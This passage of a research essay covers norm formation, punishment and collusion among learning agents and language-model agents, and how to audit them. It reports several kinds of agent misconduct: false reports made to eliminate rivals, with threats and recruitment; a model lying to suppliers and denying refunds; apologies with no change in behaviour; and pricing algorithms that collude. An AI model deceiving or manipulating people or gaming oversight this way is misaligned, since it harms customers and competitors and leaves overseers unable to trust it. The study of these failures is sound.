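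Agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry only when eating it was taboo, because punishment usually came sooner than the poisoning did. They spent even less time poisoned when the harmless berry was also taboo. To compare total points, the researchers divided training into ten periods and used 15 populations for each set of rules. Populations with two taboos earned more than those with one in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, though the difference in the sixth was not significant after correction for ten comparisons. The advantage in points did not last to the end of training.

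Köster and colleagues attribute the advantage of a second taboo to practice at punishing. Chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, whereas agents must learn to avoid each kind of berry separately. With two taboos, agents broke the rules more often early on, so they learned to punish sooner, and effective punishment then taught them to avoid both kinds. Late in training, populations with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total than those with one, even though twice as many kinds were forbidden.

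The team also tested agents one at a time in an empty room containing a single berry or a single marked agent. Those trained with two taboos were quicker to punish and more reluctant to approach the poison. Among populations with one taboo, those that punished more in early training spent less time poisoned later (correlation −0.79). With two taboos, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and not statistically significant.

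*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), an earlier version of the study, also found that some populations with one taboo relapsed into hitting agents that had broken no rule, while those with two taboos did not. The gain in points tended to be larger when more kinds of berry or a longer delay made the poison harder to identify, but the trend was uneven.

In these experiments the researchers chose the taboos and rewarded the punishers, so the question of who would bear the burden of punishing did not arise. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, let the content of the rules emerge during training. Their agents saw every punishment in the population, learned to predict what the group would disapprove of, and had a built-in motive to punish the same things. Patterns that arose by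 chance early in training then grew into norms. In two problems that required collective effort, these norms raised the agents' average reward. Vinitsky and colleagues note that real norms can also preserve inefficient economic systems or discriminate against a class of people.

### A harmless rule with harmful enforcement

The obvious objection to silly rules is that agents suffer for breaking them. Berries were plentiful, so agents lost little by avoiding a harmless one, but an agent punished for eating it lost 35 points, almost as much as it earned from nine berries. The group lost 20 points for each correct punishment, about as much as it lost when poisoned agents ate seven berries, and 55 points each time an innocent agent was punished.

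Köster and colleagues' totals already include these losses, so the extra taboo was a net benefit to the group in the middle of training. But the totals don't show which agents bore the losses. Some agents lost points for doing something harmless, much as the Awá mock one man for the length and colour of his arrows.

The experiments also compared having a silly rule only with having none. A designer could use a separate simulation to train agents to punish, or remove the silly rule once they had learned. The gain in points had disappeared by the end of training, so there would be little reason to keep the rule. Human societies cannot practice in a simulation first, so the argument may explain their customs better than it justifies giving pointless rules to AI agents.

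### Language models that punish one another

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes had language models give resources to one another, with each gift worth twice as much to the recipient as to the giver. The richer half of the agents survived each generation, and newcomers read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Cooperation increased reliably over the generations among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, but not among Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o agents.

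The researchers then let agents spend points to remove twice as many from someone else. This option raised the Claude agents' scores further but did not help the other two models. All three models date from 2024, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones, but it shows that the same opportunity to punish can have different effects in different populations. Agents may also have punished to get ahead. They had to be in the richer half to survive, so an agent could improve its chances by spending 1 point to remove 2 from a close rival.

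Language models may also be able to sustain metanorms. Anagnou and Salge cite work by Horiguchi and others (2024) in which models enforced them. But making agents more willing to punish helps only if they punish the right targets, and competition can give them a reason not to.

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied this problem in three simulated settings, where agents marketed products on social media, ran competing chatbot services, or fished in a shared lake. Each setting had published rules, such as a ban on deceptive claims, and any agent could report another. In the simplest system, a single report immediately removed the reported agent, which then earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

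Half the agents in each population were likely to misbehave. Some had instructions to win at all costs. Others came from a model that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. The badly trained agents broke the rules more often than the well-behaved half, and in the marketing and chatbot settings they filed a much larger share of false reports. As a result, the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. Only the badly trained agents wrote in their reasoning about using reports to eliminate competitors, and a few tried to recruit others to file reports or threatened their rivals.

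In the fishery, the same kind of agent reported mostly real violations. An agent there benefits from removing whoever takes too many fish, whereas a marketing agent benefits from removing any competitor, honest or not. If 16 marketing agents share 64 votes equally, removing any eight of them raises each remaining agent's share from 4 votes to 8. Agents instructed to win at all costs filed many false reports even in the fishery.

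These results show the reverse of Axelrod's problem, which was that agents punish too little because punishing lowers their own payoff. In a competitive market, an agent can remove a rival by reporting it, without losing anything itself, so agents report too much and report the wrong targets. Köster and colleagues' agents soon learned to stop hitting innocent agents because they lost 20 points each time. If those hits had earned them points, as a false report can, they would have had reason to continue. In a system like Vinitsky and colleagues', where agents learn the rules from other agents' punishments, newcomers could also learn a false rule from false accusations.

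Ye and Steinhardt's remedy was to record each agent's reliability and increase the penalty for repeated false reports. No version worked best everywhere, but the best one removed half as many good agents while removing bad ones at the same rate. Penalising false reports is also a kind of metanorm, but it punishes agents for accusing the wrong agent rather than for doing nothing, as Axelrod's metanorm does. Such penalties require some way to check whether a report is true, which is easier for a ban on deceptive claims than for a vague rule about fair dealing.

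### Stability and fairness

A large enough fine can sustain useful, pointless and harmful rules alike, so neither a rule's persistence nor its strict enforcement is evidence that it is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an AI system learning human rules could wrongly treat every enforced rule as equally important. When it could not follow them all, it would cut back on all of them equally instead of giving up the silly ones first, as it should.

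Competition between groups may slightly weaken this conclusion. Henrich and Boyd argue that once punishment has stabilised cooperation in one group, competition between groups can spread it to others. A rule that has survived such competition probably hasn't ruined the group that follows it, but it may still harm outsiders. For example, a group of sellers that punished price cuts would do well at its customers' expense.

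Competition also does not necessarily determine how members share what they produce. Anagnou and Salge describe the economist Peyton Young's survey data on sharecropping from more than 300 Indian villages. Almost everyone in a village divided the harvest between landowner and labourer on the same terms, but the terms differed even between villages with similar soil, rainfall and size of landholdings. Each custom was stable, but a labourer could be better off in one village than in another.

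The same fine can protect either a fair division or an unfair one. In the ten-unit bargaining game, suppose that blue agents ask for 7 and yellow agents for 3. Without fines, blue agents have reason to accept equal shares once 29 per cent of yellow agents insist on 5. If blue agents fine one another 2.5 for asking for only 5, an equal share leaves them with 2.5, and the threshold rises to 64 per cent. But if the group applies the same fine to demands for 7, asking for 7 earns a blue agent at most 4.5, so it does better to ask for 5 even if every yellow agent would settle for 3.

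## Tests for telling the cases apart

A designer who finds a stable pattern among agents has to work out what sustains it and, separately, who is worse off because of it. Existing tests for norms address only the first question.

### Three tests for a norm

Anagnou and Salge define norms without assuming anything about what goes on inside the agents. Their definition comes from research on animals, in which Evan Westra and colleagues looked for patterns that a community keeps up socially. If every animal in a dry landscape drinks at the same waterhole, the landscape explains the pattern and there is no norm. A norm requires agents that can affect one another. Each must also have a *stake*, something it acts as if it cares about, and the others must be able to improve or damage it. The definition leads to three tests:

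1. Does behaviour become more alike across the group?
2. Does the pattern disappear when agents can no longer affect one another's stakes?
3. Do repeated runs under similar conditions settle on different patterns?

A pattern that passes all three tests is a norm. A pattern that persists through the second test can still be a norm if the group enforced it earlier, since people often keep following a rule after enforcement ends.

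The second test needs care when the agents are sellers. If rivals could no longer affect one another's sales, each would be a monopolist and prices would stay high. A more useful experiment removes only the retaliation, for example by replacing one seller with a program that never changes its price. If the other seller then learns to undercut it, the threat of a price war was probably keeping the price high.

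The third test counts only patterns that similar groups actually reach. Like O'Connor's entropy measure, it leaves out patterns that would be stable if someone put a group in them but that no group reaches by itself. A designer has reason to include these patterns, because a designer can put a group in them.

Anagnou and Salge conclude that the shared letter in the naming game is a norm, but only a weak one, because each model has favourite letters. They don't consider it a norm in groups so large that every run ends the same way. They infer that it passes the second test from the fact that agents can affect one another's scores. Nobody has tested whether a group keeps its letter once points are no longer awarded. A group might, since agents in another naming game agreed on words without earning points.

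High prices can also be a norm. When Calvano and colleagues ran their pricing programs 1,000 times with the same settings, the price the programs settled on varied from run to run. The three tests classify both cases the same way, even though customers pay more in this one and nobody loses in the other.

### The trading speed race

Some harmful patterns are not norms. When a price changes in Chicago, the trading firm that learns of it first can profit in New York before prices there adjust. A dedicated fibre-optic cable cut the round-trip time for signals between the two cities from 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. The opportunity remained, but firms needed ever faster equipment to take it.

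Suppose two firms compete for trades worth 10 a day, and faster equipment costs 3 a day. If neither buys it, each earns 5. If only one buys it, that firm earns 7 and the other earns nothing. If both buy it, each earns 2. Buying is better whatever the other firm does, so both buy it and earn 2.

The race passes the second test, because no firm would pay for speed if it had no competitors. It fails the third, because every market that processes orders one by one as they arrive develops the same race. No firm can punish another for being fast, so firms cannot settle on a slower equilibrium. Anagnou and Salge use the term *social scaffolding* for cases like this, where the agents' effects on one another maintain the pattern but the structure of their interaction allows only one outcome.

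The remedy is to change the market's structure. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes that exchanges collect orders and process them together in an auction, perhaps every tenth of a second. A firm that gets news 3 milliseconds sooner would then have an advantage only if the news arrived just before an auction closed, or about 3 per cent of the time.

### Supplied and inherited stakes

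An agent can treat something as at stake because of its prompt or because of its training. In the naming game, the 100 points for a match come from the prompt. Anagnou and Salge call stakes from training *emulated*, because the model learned from text by people to whom something mattered and acts as if it mattered to the model too.

Zhu and others showed a model several participants giving the same wrong answer to a question it could answer correctly alone. The model often switched to their answer. The prompt offered no reward for agreeing, and the participants were only lines of text that could not react. This conformity is not a norm among the models, because none of them has ever enforced it on another, but it could become one if they could reward and punish each other. Bito and others found that five of six models conformed more under more social pressure, for example when the ballot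 was not secret or the vote would count in a performance review.

Many real instructions don't specify the stake. A company might tell a purchasing agent to "get a good deal", while the agent's training also inclines it to help the supplier's agent. Neither aim has a score, so nobody can use a payoff table to predict which norms such agents will form. Anagnou and Salge suggest giving models the same task twice, once with explicit points and once with only a description, and attributing the difference to stakes inherited from training. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning would show whether an inherited stake came from fine-tuning or earlier training. A designer can rewrite the prompt to remove a stake it supplied, but an inherited stake will remain.

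### Swapping labels

A designer can test whether a label decides who gets more by changing the label and comparing payoffs. If someone swapped Q and M in every agent's memory in the naming game, each match would still earn 100 points.

In the ten-unit bargaining game, suppose that blue agents get 7 and yellow agents 3 when they meet, and that agents of the same colour get 5 each. In large groups of equal size, blue agents average 6 and yellow agents 4. To test whether the tag causes this difference, the designer gives one yellow agent a blue tag and lets it relearn how much to demand. If partners respond to the tag, blue partners will demand 5 units and yellow partners 3, so the agent's average will rise to 6. If its average stays near 4, partners must be responding to something else, such as the agent's name.

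Retagging everyone at once would give misleading results at first. Two formerly blue agents would each see a yellow partner, ask for 7 and get nothing.

The comparison also has to be made within each run. If blue agents win in half the runs and yellow agents in the other half, both colours average 5 in mixed meetings across all runs, and these averages don't show the inequality within each run.

### Measuring what outsiders lose

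Swapping labels doesn't measure what customers lose when sellers collude, so a designer also needs a baseline for comparison. For a tag, the baseline can be the same population with the tags hidden, and for a price it is the competitive price.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) describes a market in which the competitive baseline is easy to calculate. Two sellers have costs of 0.10 and 0.20. Each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1, and buys the one whose value exceeds its price by more, or neither if both prices exceed the values. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. In a simulation in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025), two Q-learning programs usually settled on 0.60 and 0.65.

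At those prices, the sellers together gain about 18 per 1,000 buyers compared with the competitive outcome, while buyers lose about 67. The share of buyers who purchase nothing rises from 27.5 to 39 per cent. Those who drop out leave no sales record, so an investigator looking only at completed sales would underestimate the harm.

It also helps to check that the agents can find the competitive price, since a high price could otherwise be a mistake. Before testing for collusion, Keppo and colleagues confirmed that their agents came within 5 per cent of the correct prices for a monopolist and for a single round of competition.

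### Planting rule-breakers

Adding a few agents that follow another rule can show what sustains a pattern and who benefits from it. In the naming game, an agent that uses the wrong letter loses points even if nobody reacts. In the pricing experiments, rivals may respond to a price cut by lowering their own prices, and in the berry experiments, other agents chased and hit whoever ate the forbidden berry. The designer should therefore record whether the other agents change their behaviour. Only a few agents should be added, because in one naming game a single committed agent overturned the convention.

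Punishment alone does not show that the rule-breaker did anything harmful. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment by Horiguchi and others in which language models were told to be very bold and vengeful. In two of ten runs, nearly all of the models cheated, and they punished those that punished cheating.

Once pricing programs have stopped learning, an auditor can test every possible departure. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) maps how two programs respond to each combination of last round's prices. Each program has three possible prices, so there are nine combinations. In one competitive equilibrium, both programs charge the low price after all nine. In one collusive equilibrium, they keep charging the high price once both have charged it. After any of the seven combinations other than both high or both low, both charge the low price for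 one round as punishment and then return to the high one.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs that chose among fifteen prices and found that features of this kind were strongly related to profits. Three of their measures correlated with collusive profit at between 0.57 and 0.67 in absolute value. The auditor doesn't need to know costs, demand, or even which price is which.

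This method can miss collusion enforced by a permanent price war. If sellers never return to the high price after a cut, most starting points lead to the low price and the map looks competitive, even though sellers that start high stay there. In the three-price market, 27 of the 28 equilibria that looked competitive involved this kind of collusion.

Changing partners is another test. When Eschenbaum and Meylahn paired programs that had not trained together, collusion broke down, which suggests that each program had learned to coordinate with one particular rival.

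### Hiding tags and past prices

If a pattern depends on certain information, hiding that information from the agents should weaken the pattern. In earlier experiments, most models' favouritism almost vanished when Chen hid the group labels and renamed familiar candidates, and Keppo and colleagues found that prices fell when one agent had less data than its rival. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) also reports that when sellers change their prices at different times, collusion depends strongly on the information the algorithms use to set prices.

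A pattern that persists after information is hidden may still depend on that information, because agents can often infer it. A seller that cannot see a rival's price may detect a price cut from a fall in its own sales. For the same reason, hiding information is more useful as an experiment than as a general ban. A result about learning algorithms shows this, but explaining it requires the notion of regret, which is also the basis of the best-developed audit of pricing.

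### Auditing a seller's regret

Regulators often cannot inspect a seller's software, and the source code of a Q-learning program would not reveal an intention to collude anyway. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) argues that a test should use only observable data and that any seller should be able to pass it, whatever its rivals do.

Hartline, Long and Zhang's audit meets these conditions by measuring a seller's *regret*, the profit it forgoes by not charging the most profitable price given its rivals' current prices. A competitive seller charges that price, while a colluding seller passes up a profitable price cut.

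Suppose that the first seller charges 0.60 while its rival charges 0.65. In the market described above, different prices would have given it these results:

| Price | Buyers per 1,000 | Profit if its cost is 0.10 | Profit if its cost is 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 489 | 171.1 | 73.3 |
| 0.50 | 439 | 175.5 | 87.8 |
| 0.55 | 389 | 174.9 | 97.2 |
| 0.60 | 339 | 169.4 | 101.6 |
| 0.65 | 289 | 158.8 | 101.1 |

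The seller's true cost is 0.10, so it would have earned 6.1 more per 1,000 buyers by charging 0.50. This difference is its regret, which would be zero at the competitive prices.

The audit does this separately for every price the seller has used. Over T rounds, let πₜ(p) be the probability that the seller charges p in round t, xₜ(p) the share of buyers it would then sell to, and c its cost. Its *calibrated regret* is

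R(c) = Σₚ max_q (1/T) Σₜ πₜ(p)[(q − c)xₜ(q) − (p − c)xₜ(p)].

For each price p, the auditor finds the replacement q that would have earned the most and adds up the gains.

A simpler test would compare the seller's profit with what the best single price would earn, but a seller with private information could collude and still pass. Suppose the rival always charges 0.66, and the first seller can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, earning 178 per 1,000 buyers. No single price would earn more than 177, so the seller passes the simpler test. But the calibrated test detects that it could earn 191 by lowering only the 0.66 price to 0.60.

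Judging each price separately also allows for reasons other than collusion why prices move together. For example, hotels in a business district all charge more on weekdays because demand is higher, and each can be setting its best price for each day without colluding.

An audit has four steps:

1. The auditor estimates what the seller would have sold at other prices. This is possible if the seller sometimes varies its price at random and records the probabilities. If it charges 0.50 with a probability of 1 per cent, each sale at that price counts a hundred times, which gives the right average over many rounds.
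2. The auditor calculates the regret for every cost that the seller might plausibly have.
3. The auditor uses the cost that gives the lowest regret.
4. The auditor adds a margin for statistical error and passes the seller if the total is below a set limit.

In the first version of the audit, a seller had to try every possible price. The 2025 version removes this requirement. For a price the seller never tried, the auditor instead makes the pessimistic assumption that the seller would have sold as much as it did at the next lower price it tried, or sold to every buyer if it tried no lower price. A seller that has only ever charged 0.60 will fail, because the auditor assumes that everyone would have bought at 0.55.

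The guarantee requires a lot of data. Let k be the number of prices, P the highest price, r the regret that a seller may have and still be sure of a fair chance to pass, π the lowest probability with which it uses any of its prices, and α the permitted chance of error. The number of rounds must be at least

T = 2 ln(2k²/α) × (kP/r)² × (1/π + 1)².

With this much data, a seller whose regret is at most r passes with probability at least 1 − α, and one whose regret is at least 2r even at the most favourable cost fails with at least the same probability. Suppose the seller chooses among ten prices up to 1 and uses each at least 5 per cent of the time, with r = 0.01 and α = 5 per cent. The formula gives about 7 billion rounds, and halving r would quadruple that number. This is a worst-case figure, but Hartline and colleagues accept that the audit suits online markets with very frequent sales better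 than others.

Not knowing the seller's cost is a more basic problem. In the table, a price of 0.60 is too high for a seller with a cost of 0.10 but the best of these prices for one with a cost of 0.30. In the simulation with Q-learning programs, estimated regret was about 12 per 1,000 buyers at the true cost and about 3 at an assumed cost of 0.30. If the limit were 6, a regulator who considered 0.30 plausible would pass a seller that was overcharging. Hartline and colleagues therefore recommend investigating what costs are reasonable in the industry.

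Sellers that set the wrong price by mistake also fail the test. This protects customers when the price is too high, but a seller that charges too little would fail as well.

Regulators also have to audit every seller. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) shows that if one seller uses an algorithm that eliminates calibrated regret, a rival can raise both sellers' revenue by drawing its prices at random from a fixed distribution. The first seller would pass the audit, but Hartline and colleagues point out that the rival would fail, because it could have earned more by responding to the first seller's prices.

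Hartline, Wang and Zhang proved that an algorithm that eliminates calibrated regret can't always avoid generating useful information about its opponent, even if it sees only its own payoffs (*The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, 2026).

In a simplified version of their proof, action A yields ½ per round for 50 rounds and then −1 per round for 50 more. Action B yields −1 and then 1 over the same two halves, and action C always yields 0. Playing any single action for all 100 rounds earns at most 0. But an algorithm with no calibrated regret at any point must play A throughout the first half, earning 25. In the second half it can play A at most 25 times, or it would regret not having played C. It must play B in the remaining rounds, so it earns at least 25 overall. Its choices thus reflect what the opponent is doing, and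 it profits from that. A law against all implicit exchange of information would therefore rule out some algorithms that compete properly, which is why Hartline and colleagues prefer to test outcomes.

### Five patterns compared

The table below applies the checks to five patterns. E marks entries based on experiments, simulations or market records, and I marks inferences from payoffs or theory. The taboo in the table is a ban on eating a harmless berry.

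| Check | Shared name | Unequal split by tag | Collusive price | Pointless taboo | Speed race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a regularity? | Yes (E) | Yes (E) | Yes (E) | Yes (E) | Yes (E) |
| Does it vanish without influence over others' stakes? | Uncertain (I) | Yes (I) | Yes, if it rests on retaliation (I) | Yes (I) | Yes (I) |
| Do runs end differently? | Yes, in small groups (E) | Yes (E) | Yes (E) | Yes (I) | No (I) |
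| Does swapping labels change an agent's payoff? | No (I) | Yes (I) | No, if costs are equal (I) | No, if the berries are equally good (I) | No (I) |
| Who loses compared with the baseline? | Nobody (I) | The disfavoured group (E) | Customers (E) | Agents that others punish (E) | The firms and other investors (I) |
| Who punishes a rule-breaker? | Usually nobody (I) | Nobody, but the favoured group keeps its demand (I) | Rival sellers, in some experiments (E) | Other members (E) | Nobody (I) |
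| Does it survive hidden information? | No tag or price to hide | No, if tags are hidden (I) | Weakens with less price data (E) | No, if nobody can see who ate the berry (I) | Yes (I) |
| Does it involve regret? | No (I) | No (I) | Yes (E) | No, if punishment is reliable (I) | No (I) |

Only the collusive price involves regret. Yellow agents that accept 3 are doing the best they can given what blue agents demand, so an unequal split would pass the audit. Trading firms that overspend on speed would pass too.

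### Where the checks go wrong

Too few runs can make a pattern look inevitable. If an alternative has a 10 per cent chance of emerging in each run, there is a 35 per cent chance that it will fail to appear in ten runs, and it takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5 per cent. Test groups should be the same size as the groups planned for actual use, since large groups can be much more predictable than small ones.

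A check also detects harm only to the people whose losses it measures. In the vending simulations, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to fix prices but lied to suppliers and denied customers refunds. Comparing prices with the competitive level would not have revealed the lies or the denied refunds.

Language models may discuss a norm without following it. Anagnou and Salge warn that an agent may apologise after a penalty and promise to change, then carry on as before. If a harsher penalty changes only the apology, the penalty doesn't affect anything the agent cares about, judging by its behaviour. The tests should therefore measure what agents do.

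Laboratory payoffs can also distort results. In Chen's experiments, favouritism based on a label alone shrank once agents could keep points for themselves, so a test with nothing at stake would have exaggerated it. Real companies also use different models, prompts and data from one another, and these differences tend to weaken collusion, though not in every combination. Anagnou and Salge propose reconstructing a situation from the logs of deployed agents and replaying it with some channel of influence removed, which would bring tests closer to real conditions.

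Finally, a regret test can mistake useful cooperation for collusion. The agents that help each other's servers during busy periods could each save 1 in any round by refusing, so each has a regret of 1 per round. An auditor would have to measure the effect on users to distinguish these agents from colluding sellers.
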